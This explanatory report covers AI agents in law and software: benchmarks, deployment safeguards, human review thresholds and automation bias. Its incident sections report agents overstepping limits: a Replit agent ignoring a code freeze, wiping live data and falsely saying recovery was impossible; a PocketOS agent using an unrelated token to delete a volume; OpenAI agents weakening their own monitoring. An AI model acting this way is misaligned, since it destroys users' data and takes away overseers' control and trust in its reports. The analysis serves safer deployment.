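Benchmarks supply all the relevant facts, but a person without legal training may not know which ones to mention. In the British medical trial discussed earlier, models did much worse when members of the public had to describe the problem themselves. A tenant may not realise that a text message from the landlord counts as notice, so the agent has to ask. The tenant also can't judge the answer, and may have to pay the other side's costs if the agent invents a case. A chat with a public AI service may also become evidence, whereas conversations with a lawyer are usually privileged.

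Bad AI-written filings also burden opponents and judges. An opponent has to pay a lawyer to answer a meritless claim, even if an agent wrote it in a minute. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that judges complain that fake citations distract them from the merits. It is harder to prove that AI has increased the number of lawsuits, as Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* acknowledges. Some of any increase would come from people with good claims who would previously have given up.

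These objections apply most to a general agent that advises anyone on anything, and less to Garfield.Law, which handles one type of claim and has solicitors who are responsible for its work. A US state could license narrow agents on similar terms, starting with answers to debt lawsuits, and require each company to compare its clients' results with those of people who had no help. Courts already record who responded, who lost by default and how much they had to pay.

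## Software: writing, approving and releasing code

Software has better tools for catching an agent's errors than finance, clinical assessment or law. A team can run a change on a test system, give it to a few customers before the rest and restore the old version if something breaks, whereas a lawyer cannot file a claim in a practice court first and a doctor cannot take back a pill. But the software tools mostly catch errors that somebody thought to look for, and they help little if the agent has enough access to delete live data.

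### From a request to a running system

Suppose a company that sells gym memberships stores prices in dollars and keeps finding rounding errors in its accounts. A manager asks an agent to store prices in cents instead, so that a $49 membership becomes 4,900.

The agent reads the repository, which holds the program's code and its history. It finds every place where the billing program uses a price, edits the code and writes a script to convert the existing records. Then it runs the tests, small programs that check whether known inputs produce the expected results. If the tests pass, the agent opens a pull request, a proposal to add the change to the shared code. A maintainer, one of the developers responsible for that code, reads the proposal and either merges it or asks for corrections.

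Customers see a change only after a deployment system installs the new version on the live servers. Monitoring software then checks for crashes and slow pages.

An agent can carry out any of these steps, and teams differ on which ones need a person's approval. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes an example from Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix.

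The gym company's change works in the billing program, but the finance department has its own refund script in another repository. The script reads the same database on the first of each month and still treats every price as dollars, so a member who is owed $49 receives $4,900.

### Why passing tests can hide a wrong change

The tests pass because they cover only the billing program. Any tests the agent added would check that the price is now 4,900. That would confirm that the code does what the agent intended, but not that the change works for the rest of the company.

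Tests also miss simpler errors. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives the example of a request that mentions a bug in one part of a program when a similar part has the same bug. An agent that fixes only the part mentioned will pass a test written for that part and leave the other broken.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examined whether project maintainers would accept AI-written code that passes automated tests. Four maintainers of three open-source Python projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests, and 47 human-written changes, without knowing which were which. The projects had already merged all the human changes, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them in the study, so their decisions were partly subjective. After adjusting for this, METR found that the maintainers would not merge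 roughly half of the AI changes that had passed the tests. Some were badly written, some broke other code and some did not fix the problem.

The newest model in that study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and the agents could not revise their work after feedback. Current models would probably do better. But *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports a vendor's test from July 2026 in which GPT-5.5 solved 56.8% of tasks on a basic measure and still only 15.9% when the solution also had to meet design standards. Claude Fable 5 solved fewer tasks than GPT-5.5 on the basic measure (46.5%) but more when design counted (29.1%). Poor design makes the next change harder to get right, even if customers never notice it.

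### Why SWE-bench Verified lost its value

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard measure of coding agents. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes it on its page *SWE-bench Verified* as a set of 500 reported problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent edits the code, and a program grades the result by running tests. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

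OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for stopping.

One is that the tests reject correct work. Engineers audited 138 problems that an earlier OpenAI model, o3, had not solved consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one, the tests require a function called "get_annotation", a name the problem description never mentions, so an agent that solves the problem but picks another name fails. In another, the tests check all three faults that the original developers fixed together, but the description covers only one.

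The 138 audited problems were unusually hard for o3, so the share of flawed problems in the whole benchmark is probably lower than the audit's 59.4%. But the 82 flawed problems found in the audit already make up 16% of the benchmark's 500.

The other reason is that models had seen some of the answers in training. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a problem's description and the exact correction when given only the problem's identification number. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In its reasoning on one of them, it recalled a project's release notes mentioning an option that the hidden tests required.

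According to Brand and Denain, who reviewed the benchmark for Epoch AI, SWE-bench Verified consists mainly of simple bug fixes in familiar open-source repositories, so it can't test the claim that agents fail on unfamiliar cases. A company's private billing code is not in the training text, and a high score on public projects is weak evidence that an agent can work on it.

### FrontierCode 2.0

Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, built FrontierCode to test whether a maintainer would accept an agent's change. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks based on projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The requests omit details, as real ones do, so the agent has to work out from the existing code which conventions to follow and what else its change might affect.

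Anthropic announced the current leader, Claude Fable 5.2, in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's comparison Fable scored 49.1%, GPT-6 Astra 42.8% and Gemini 4 Carbon 41.1%. Carbon ran at a medium effort setting and Fable at a very high one, so the gap between them may be due as much to the settings as to the models.

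Each task has weighted criteria, some of them blocking. A change that fails a blocking criterion scores zero, and any other change earns the weight of the criteria it meets. A score of 49.1% therefore doesn't mean that maintainers would merge 49.1% of the changes. An agent that submits five perfect changes and five blocked ones would score 50%, as would an agent whose ten changes all meet every blocking criterion but earn only half the available weight. The first agent's blocked changes could do damage if nobody noticed them, while the second agent's changes mostly need tidying up.

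The harder requirements in version 2.0 of the benchmark separate models that had scored similarly on version 1.1. The gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon grew from 7 points to 19. More computing effort did not always improve scores. Franzen reports that Fable 5.2 scored lower at its maximum setting, which cost an average of $44.70 per task, than at the cheaper setting just below it.

Human-written code is an imperfect standard for comparison. In 80% of FrontierCode's tasks, the reference solution differs from the code that the project merged. Cognition's audits often found subtle cases that the original developers had missed, and one audit found a security vulnerability. The benchmark has no score for human developers working under the same conditions.

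### Results from daily work

Benchmarks end when the agent submits its code. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports figures from agents working for the company's researchers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the following estimates of how often agents finished without human intervention.

| Work | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
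| Tasks that would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| Tasks that would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | | 79% (August–October) |
| Writing code that runs models and serves them to users | | 25% (August–October) |

OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the rise since March does not measure the models' improvement alone. The 25% means that in three-quarters of cases the agent failed or a person had to step in, not that three-quarters of the serving code was wrong when it went live.

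The difference between 79% and 25% matters because agents do worse at the more consequential job. An agent that watches a training run can raise a false alarm or miss a problem, but serving code handles every customer's request. OpenAI's figures don't explain the difference. Serving code is plausibly harder because it has to fit a large system of machines, traffic patterns and other teams' programs, and the agent can read files covering only part of that system.

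There is much less field data on failures after release. Google's 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals found that teams that used AI more released software faster but had less stable releases. The survey relies on self-reports and can't show that AI caused the instability. In a December 2025 analysis of 470 open-source pull requests, the code review company CodeRabbit found about 1.7 times as many issues in AI-assisted changes as in human ones. But CodeRabbit sells a tool that finds such issues, and many of the issues would never have caused a failure. To measure how its own agents perform, a team could mark each AI-assisted change and count how many it later has to reverse or repair.

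### Systems that nobody has written down

An agent working on the gym company's code would probably search for other uses of the price field before changing it. The search would find none outside the billing program, because the refund script is in a repository the agent cannot see. This result shows only that nothing else in the searchable files uses the field, but the agent could mistake it for confirmation that the change is safe.

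Old systems have many dependencies like this. A supplier's program may rely on a report arriving at 6 a.m., or a spreadsheet may need a column to be in a certain position, and the people who set them up may have left. A new human developer would make the same mistake as the agent, but one who had worked there for five years might remember the refund script, or at least know to ask finance.

A better model alone won't help with this or any other unwritten convention, but the team can look for the missing fact by recording which programs read the price field in the running system. The team would have to record for at least a month to catch a script that runs monthly.

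Written knowledge can also be wrong. In March 2026, after failures on its shopping site, Amazon published an account of the incidents it had reviewed. It said that none involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, according to Amazon, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

Compared with most of the evidence from finance, these examples better fit the claim that agents fail on unfamiliar cases. But they support only half of it, because neither Cognition's scores nor OpenAI's success rates measure whether an agent is as confident in an undocumented system as in a well-known one.

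### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, spent several days building an application with an agent from the coding company Replit. His posts at the time, the agent's messages and the reply from Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, document what happened.

*Instructions.* Lemkin had declared a freeze and told the agent repeatedly to make no more changes without his permission.

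*Permissions.* The freeze was only an instruction in the conversation, so the agent could still run commands. The development version of the application used the same database as the live version.

After a database query returned empty results, the agent ran a command that altered the database's structure. The command wiped the live data, including records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

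When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent admitted that it had ignored the freeze and wrote that it had "panicked". It also told him that he could not restore the data.

*Recovery.* Lemkin tried Replit's rollback feature anyway, and it worked.

The agent's claim that it "panicked", which made headlines, is poor evidence of why it acted. A language model asked to explain a disaster produces a likely explanation, and people who delete databases often write that they panicked. The agent's false statement about recovery was more dangerous, because a user who believed it might have given up or overwritten the data that the rollback needed.

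The agent made at least two errors. It acted without permission, then gave wrong advice about recovery. Both errors arose in ordinary circumstances, as empty query results are common in software development and the instruction to stop was clear. Replit's response dealt mainly with permissions. Masad called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones. He also promised a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything.

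### Model errors and excessive permissions

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. According to the company's founder, Jer Crane, the agent was the Cursor editor running Claude Opus 4.6, and it was doing a routine job in a test environment. When a login problem blocked it, the agent decided to delete a storage volume, searched for a way to do so, and found an access token in an unrelated file.

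The company had created that token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed the holder to delete anything in the company's account at Railway, the hosting provider. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups, because Railway kept them in the same volume. PocketOS's latest copy elsewhere was three months old. Railway later restored the data. Its chief executive said that the agent had used an old interface that lacked the usual delay before deletion, and that Railway had since added one.

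The *Financial Times* reported that in December 2025 engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a live system, and that the agent chose to delete the environment and recreate it, which interrupted a service for 13 hours. In a reply published in February 2026, Amazon said that the interruption affected only a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of its 39 regions, and that a user's misconfigured access controls, not AI, had caused it. Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action.

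| Incident | What the agent got wrong | What let the error do so much damage |
|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | It changed a database during a freeze and denied that recovery was possible | Development and live versions shared a database |
| Amazon, December 2025 | It reportedly chose to delete and rebuild a live system | The engineer's role had broader access than intended |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | It deleted a volume without checking what the volume held | A token with unlimited access, instant deletion, and backups in the same place |

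Amazon is right that tighter access would have stopped the deletion, whether a person or an agent attempted it. But the agent's choice still mattered, because an experienced engineer with the same access would seldom rebuild a live system to fix a small fault. Permissions that had caused no trouble for years can therefore become dangerous when an agent inherits them. Restricting access is still quicker than waiting for a better model, because a company can do it in an afternoon.

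An agent may also have access to the controls meant to catch its misbehaviour. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI said in an incident report published on 20 October 2026 that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. ABC News, in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026), adds that the agents had taken routine instructions as permission, and that OpenAI had no satisfying explanation. Keeping the monitoring in a system that the agent cannot edit would prevent this, whatever the explanation.

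### What each safeguard misses

Software teams combine several safeguards because each has gaps.

| Safeguard | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Wrong results in situations that somebody specified | The refund script in another repository |
| Code review | Bad design, and problems the reviewer knows to look for | Dependencies that neither the code nor the reviewer's memory reveals |
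| Restricted permissions | Actions outside the agent's job, such as deleting a database | Wrong changes that are part of the job |
| Separate environments | Experiments that would damage live data | Faults that appear only with live data, and stray tokens that open the live system |
| Backups | Lost data | Anything written since the last copy, and everything if the agent can delete the copies |
| Staged release | Common faults that monitoring can detect | Rare, delayed or silent faults |
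| Automatic rollback | Crashes soon after a release | Effects outside the program, such as payments |

Code review depends on a person's attention, and agents can produce changes faster than people can read them. Researchers at OpenAI complained about "AI slop" in interviews for the company's November report, according to The Rundown AI. If a reviewer has an hour a day and each change needs 15 minutes, the reviewer can properly review four changes a day. If an agent submits 20 a day, the reviewer must either spend only three minutes on each or let the queue grow by 16 a day.

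The same error can get past several of these checks. The gym company's price change passes the tests, looks sensible to the reviewer and needs no special permission. A test environment would reveal the problem only if it included a copy of the finance department's script, which nobody on the billing team knows about. A cap in the payment system, the same protection that banks use, may be the best chance of stopping the $4,900 refunds.

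### How much a trial release can show

In a staged release, also called a canary release, the team sends a small share of traffic to the new version and compares it with the old one. Suppose the new version fails on 1 in 1,000 requests and the trial covers 10,000. The expected number of failures is

10,000 × 0.001 = 10.

The chance of seeing none at all is

0.999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.005%,

so the fault will almost certainly appear. Whether anyone recognises it is less certain. If the old version already fails on 2 requests in 1,000 because of bad connections, the team expects about 20 failures in the trial anyway. The new fault raises that to about 30. The usual random variation is around √20 ≈ 4.5, so 30 failures are suspicious but could, on a bad day, be chance. Ten times as many requests would settle the matter, with about 300 failures against an expected 200.

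The trial can easily miss a rarer fault. If a fault affects 1 request in 100,000, the expected number of failures in the trial is 0.1, and there is a 90% chance of seeing none. After the full release, a service that handles 100 million requests a day would then produce 1,000 failures daily.

The calculation assumes that the fault occurs at random. The refund script runs once a month, so a trial that starts on the 5th and ends on the 6th can't reveal its error, however many requests it covers. The trial also has to count the right kind of failure, because monitoring software detects a crash but records an incorrect refund of $4,900 as a successful payment.

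### The time left to react

Many companies set a target for availability, the share of time that a service works. A month of 30 days has 30 × 24 × 60 = 43,200 minutes, so a target of 99.9% allows

43,200 × 0.001 ≈ 43 minutes

of outage. Suppose a faulty release takes the whole service down. If the team needs 10 minutes to notice, 15 to find the cause and 20 to restore the old version, one release has used up the month's allowance and two minutes more.

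Automatic rollback shortens an outage by restoring the old version as soon as errors pass a set limit, without waiting for a diagnosis. If rollback takes five minutes, the team has 38 minutes of allowed downtime left. A staged release saves even more of that allowance. When only 5% of traffic goes to the new version, a 45-minute failure affects about as many requests as a complete outage of 2.25 minutes, if traffic is steady. Teams that let agents release code several times a day need both, because a person who must approve every reversal becomes the slowest part of the process.

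A 99.99% availability target allows 4.3 minutes of downtime a month, which is hardly enough time for an engineer to wake up and open a laptop. The target doesn't cover accuracy, so an online shop that charges every customer the wrong price can have perfect availability.

### What rollback cannot undo

Rollback restores a program's earlier code, but it does not bring back deleted records, which need a backup. It also cannot recall an email, a leaked password or a payment that has reached someone else's bank. The gym company could restore its old billing program in minutes and still spend months asking former members to return the money.

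Restoring old code can make things worse. After the switch from dollars to cents, the database holds 4,900 for a $49 membership. If the team restores only the code, the old program reads that number as dollars and charges new members $4,900. The team also has to convert the prices back, including any that customers or staff have added since the release. Knight Capital's engineers made a similar mistake in 2012, when they removed their new code and made the problem worse.

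Teams commonly split such a change into stages as a precaution. The new program first writes both versions of the price, in separate fields, while every other program keeps using the old field. The team moves the other programs over one at a time and deletes the old field only after no program has read it for a full billing cycle. An agent can do most of this work, but someone has to decide that it is worth several weeks of delay. Teams can similarly guard against mistaken deletions by delaying them a day or more, which Railway's older interface did not do.

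### Who may release code

Developers generally don't need a professional licence or outside approval to release software. A company can let an agent change the program that bills a million customers without telling anyone, but a person who used the same agent to give those customers legal advice could be breaking the law in many US states.

The main exceptions depend on what the software does. An important change to a medical device may need new clearance from the FDA, and a car maker may need approval for updates that affect a vehicle's certified functions. In finance, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires banks to record, test and approve changes to their systems, but no regulator reviews each release.

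This freedom is reasonable because most changes are small and reversible, and a large service may make hundreds of them a day. Requiring outside approval would also delay urgent security fixes, which could harm customers more than an occasional bad release does. The argument is weaker for irreversible actions, such as deleting data or changing how a program sends payments. But a law covering only those actions would be hard to write, because a small edit that is harmless in one system can do severe damage in another.

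#### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to a general law on software quality, though it covers only security. It applies to hardware and software products that companies supply commercially in the EU and that can connect to a device or network. A gym company's phone app would count, as would the company's own servers behind it if the app needed them for one of its functions. The act does not cover ordinary websites or programs for internal use, and it leaves out medical devices and cars because other laws cover them.

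The act took effect in stages.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 10 December 2024 | The act enters into force |
| 11 June 2026 | Rules for the bodies that will assess products |
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers must report exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents |
| 11 December 2027 | The remaining duties, including secure design and security updates |

Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in one of their products, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. They must send a final report within 14 days after a fix becomes available. For a severe security incident, the first two deadlines are the same, but the final report is due a month after the fuller notification. The reporting duties also cover products that were already on sale.

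From December 2027, manufacturers will have to assess a product's security risks, supply it without known exploitable vulnerabilities and keep a list of its software components. They must also handle vulnerabilities for a support period, normally at least five years. Most manufacturers may assess their own products, but some important types, such as firewalls, need an outside assessment. Fines for breaking the main duties can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

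The act does not distinguish between code written by a person and code written by an agent. If an agent adds a security flaw to the gym company's app, the company has the same duties as if an employee had added it. A later change that affects the product's compliance with the security requirements, or alters its intended purpose, can count as a "substantial modification" and require a new assessment. A company whose agents release code every day will therefore need a way to recognise such changes before release.

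The act does not require the company to limit an agent's permissions as such, or to have a person approve each release. It also does little about mistakes unrelated to security. A secure app that mistakenly refunds customers a hundred times what they are owed could still meet all of the act's requirements. Customers who lose money through a non-security mistake have to rely on contract and consumer law, and in some cases on product liability.

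## Passing doubtful cases to a human reviewer

Checking everything an agent does uses up much of the time the agent saves, so many organisations send a person only the doubtful cases. This handover has three parts: a confidence signal that ranks the cases, a threshold that determines which ones the agent keeps, and a reviewer who judges the rest. An error can get through because the agent was overconfident and kept the case, or because the reviewer approved it.

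### Where 50 errors go

Researchers call this arrangement selective prediction and describe it by its coverage, the share of cases the agent keeps, and its selective risk, the error rate among those cases.

Suppose an agent handles 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. It flags 200 cases for review, including 30 of the 50 it got wrong. Reviewers catch 70% of the errors in the flagged cases.

| | Errors |
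|---|---|
| In all 1,000 cases | 50 |
| In the 200 flagged cases | 30 |
| Reviewers catch | 21 |
| Reviewers miss | 9 |
| In the 800 cases the agent keeps | 20 |
| Remaining after review | 29 |

Coverage is 80% and selective risk is 20/800 = 2.5%, half the agent's original error rate. But 29 errors remain, and no person ever saw 20 of them. If f is the share of errors that the agent flags and d is the share of those that reviewers catch, the number remaining is

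50 × (1 − f × d) = 50 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.7) = 29.

Better reviewers who caught 90% of the flagged errors would leave 23 errors, and even perfect ones would leave 20. If the signal flagged 90% of all errors, the original reviewers would leave about 19.

If agents are confidently wrong on unfamiliar cases, those cases will be among the 20 that no reviewer sees. An organisation can reduce this risk by flagging some cases regardless of the agent's confidence, as Utah does when a patient has a newer prescription with a different dose. It can also check random samples of the cases the agent keeps. These samples would catch few errors but would show over time whether the threshold is too low.

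### When an agent should act alone

Let p be the agent's chance of being right, R the cost of a review and L the loss from an uncaught error. Acting alone costs (1 − p) × L on average. If review always catches the error, it costs R. The agent should therefore act alone only when

(1 − p) × L < R, or p > 1 − R/L.

If a review costs $20 and an uncaught error costs $10,000, the confidence threshold for acting without review is 1 − 20/10,000 = 99.8%. If an error costs $100, the threshold falls to 80%. An agent that renews both vitamins and blood thinners therefore needs more than one threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) traces the idea of answering only above a cost-based threshold to Chow's work in 1970.

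Real reviewers miss some errors. If they catch a share d of them, review prevents an average loss of only (1 − p) × d × L, and the threshold becomes 1 − R/(dL). With d at 70%, the threshold drops slightly, to 99.7%, because each review prevents less loss on average.

Few agents can report their confidence this finely. An agent that states 95% confidence on everything would have to send every case to a person. To show that an agent is wrong less than 0.2% of the time above its threshold, an organisation would need about 1,500 such decisions in a row without an error. This follows from the rule of thumb that ruling out a failure rate p takes about 3/p trials without a failure.

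In the example of 1,000 cases, reviewing the other 800 would cost $16,000 and save $140,000 by catching 70% of their 20 errors. But this assumes that reviewers would still catch 70% with five times as many cases to read.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets a threshold from past cases without assuming the model's stated confidence is accurate. Suppose an agent sorts messages from patients into four levels of urgency, and a clinic has 999 old messages whose right level it knows. For each message, the clinic scores how poorly the right level fits the model's output, for example as 1 minus the probability the model gave that level. The cut-off is the 950th smallest of the 999 scores.

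When a new message arrives, the agent keeps every level whose strangeness score is at or below the cut-off. If exactly one level remains, the agent acts on it. Otherwise, a nurse decides.

If the new message comes from the same mix as the old ones, the score of its correct level is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places when all the scores are ranked together. It has a 95% chance of falling in the first 950, so the agent's list contains the correct level at least 95% of the time. This holds even if the model is badly calibrated, although a poor model will produce longer lists and leave more work for the nurse.

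The guarantee is an average over all messages. If 5% of them come from patients with kidney disease, the lists could contain the right level for 97% of other patients and only 57% of these, because

0.95 × 97% + 0.05 × 57% = 95%.

The guarantee also doesn't apply separately to the cases the agent keeps. If half the lists contain a single level and all the misses fall among them, the agent is wrong on 10% of the messages it handles alone. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a related rule that limits the error rate among the answers a model gives, which is closer to what the clinic needs.

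The argument fails when new cases differ from the calibration data. If a new disease appears, the old messages can't be used to predict how unusual the model will rate its symptoms. The right level's score is then no longer equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, and the agent may produce a short list that omits the right level while the clinic still believes that 95% of lists include it. The clinic can recalibrate, but only after someone has worked out the right level for enough of the new cases.

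Moon measured a similar failure with a simpler threshold. Small open models estimated the chance that their own answers were right, and Moon corrected the estimates using questions with known answers. The models answered only when the corrected estimate reached 75%. When the corrections came from the same mix of questions as the test, the models answered 17% of questions and got 82% of those right. With corrections from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, they answered 29% of the questions in PopQA, which includes many obscure facts, and scored worse than if they had declined them all. With corrections from PopQA, the threshold was too cautious on TriviaQA. So a threshold set on easy cases can fail on harder ones with no visible sign.

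### Telling a model when to abstain

A developer can write the threshold into the agent's instructions, but the wording of those instructions may affect how often the agent declines to answer much more than the threshold does. Moon tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, telling them to answer only if their chance of being right exceeded a stated figure. The models declined 20% of questions at a threshold of 75%. When Moon added a line limiting the reply to an answer or "I abstain", they declined 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the share they declined by less than one percentage point.

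Ordinary software that applied the threshold to the models' corrected estimates behaved very differently.

| Threshold | Model decides: answered | Accuracy | Software decides: answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% |
| 75% | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% |
| 90% | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% |

Moon tested models far smaller than those in leading agents. Kalai and colleagues tested frontier models, which did decline to answer more often as the stated threshold rose, though not often enough.

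Moon trained one of the models to follow stated thresholds, and at a threshold of 75% it answered only 1% of questions. After Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words", it answered more than 93%. Somebody who edits an agent's instructions to make its messages shorter could therefore remove a safeguard like this.

Zong and colleagues tested a fuller set of instructions, called I-CALM, on PopQA with several models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. The instructions request a confidence score, list the points for right answers, wrong answers and "I don't know", and include principles such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence."

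| Method, GPT-5 mini | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the question plainly | 97% | 53.3% |
| Ask it to say "I don't know" if uncertain | 29.0% | 22.0% |
| I-CALM | 56.4% | 35.5% |
| Keep the answers with the highest stated confidence | 56.4% | 32.3% |

At the same coverage, sorting GPT-5 mini's answers by stated confidence worked slightly better than I-CALM. I-CALM did better on the other two models in this comparison, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 3 8B.

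The announced points affected behaviour, but not in the way the arithmetic requires. Without the added principles, GPT-5 mini was wrong on 41.8% of the questions it answered when a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 and declining earned 0.4. Zong and colleagues then raised the penalty to 100 points. Answering should now pay only when

p − 100 × (1 − p) > 0.4, or p > 99.4%,

yet the share of wrong answers was 42.5%. When they instead raised the reward for declining to 40 points, 40 times what a right answer earned, the model should never have answered. It still answered about two-thirds of the questions it would get right.

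A company that needs a 99.8% threshold therefore can't get it just by telling the agent to apply one. It can instead ask the agent for a confidence score and have separate software decide whether the agent may proceed. With this setup, a stricter threshold at least reduces the number of cases the agent handles itself. Both studies used short factual questions. A long task would be harder because the agent has to detect its uncertainty before it takes a harmful step.

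### When people accept wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output and miss its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025. Its 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers gave half the physicians the original recommendations and gave the other half a version with errors planted in three of the six cases.

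Physicians with the original advice scored an average of 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those with the flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with the original advice and 76.1% with the flawed advice. Using the advice was optional, but about 70% of participants consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

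The average includes three cases without planted errors. If the harm was confined to the other three, it was about twice the average in those cases. The trial had no group that worked without AI, so it doesn't show whether bad advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations lowered accuracy below the baseline.

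Experience gives only partial protection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, another review, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct in order to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
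|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The people most easily misled may also gain the most from good advice. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that language models' lists of possible diagnoses helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and that much of the benefit disappeared when the lists were biased.

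#### Lawyers and loan officers

Experiments that plant errors in a tool's advice measure how much wrong advice harms a reviewer's accuracy. Whether the tool helps overall also depends on how often its advice is correct. If correct advice raises a reviewer's accuracy by 10 percentage points and wrong advice lowers it by 40, the tool helps only if more than 80% of its advice is correct.

Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, tested an AI assistant without altering its natural mix of right and wrong advice. A default judgment is a ruling against someone who never answered a lawsuit. The researchers audited 188 such judgments for debt buyers in Los Angeles and found that 4% had defects so serious that the court should have refused them. Their assistant checks each case against the legal requirements and cites the passages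 it relied on. In a controlled study, 66 law students were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster with the assistant than without it. The students had more time than court staff do, so they may have checked the advice more carefully.

In lending, reviewers sometimes trust a model too little. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) asked 150 loan specialists to approve or refuse real past applications and paid them $0.10 for each correct decision. Some saw no AI output, some saw a conventional model's risk score, and others saw only whether the score was above a threshold. Specialists who saw only whether the score was above 50% were 4 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the full score and 6 points more accurate than those without AI. Some specialists had given the full score too little weight, and the simpler signal made the model easier to follow.

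By contrast, ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question AI recommendations. The two results can both be right because the specialists in Dreyfuss and Hoong's experiment had no useful information beyond what the model had already used, so overruling it could only make decisions worse on average. A loan officer who has met the borrower may know more. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied a financial technology company's small-business loans and found that officers added more profit to the AI's recommendations when decisions relied more on "soft" information, which is hard to put into a database.

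It makes sense to send unfamiliar cases to a human reviewer, but only if the reviewer has the information the agent lacks. If a borrower is in a new line of business, for example, a loan officer who reads the same file as the agent may add very little.

#### Code reviewers

There is less evidence on software. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers received reviews written by a language model. The reviews increased the number of minor problems the developers found, but not the number of serious ones, and saved no time. This suggests that even accurate AI advice can direct attention to the wrong places. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (October 2026) still called for controlled studies of automation bias and fatigue among people who review AI-written code.

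### Workload, rare errors and polished explanations

Research attorneys at the Los Angeles court have an average of four minutes to check a default judgment request against more than a dozen requirements, or at most 20 seconds each. The trained assistants who audited the cases for Worledge and colleagues took 14 minutes per case. Software teams face similar time pressure. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites data from more than 10,000 developers showing that the time spent on each proposed change rose by 91% in teams that used AI heavily.

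Lowering the threshold for flagging cases can therefore reduce the number of errors that reviewers catch. In the example of 1,000 cases, suppose the company flags 400 instead of 200, and the flagged cases now contain 40 of the 50 errors. If reviewers have half as long for each case and their catch rate falls from 70% to 40%, they catch 16 errors instead of 21.

Errors are also harder to notice when they are rare. In a 2005 experiment, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in images that resembled luggage X-rays. The participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. Checking an argument is a different task, but a reviewer who has approved the last 99 memos has a similar reason to expect nothing wrong in the next one.

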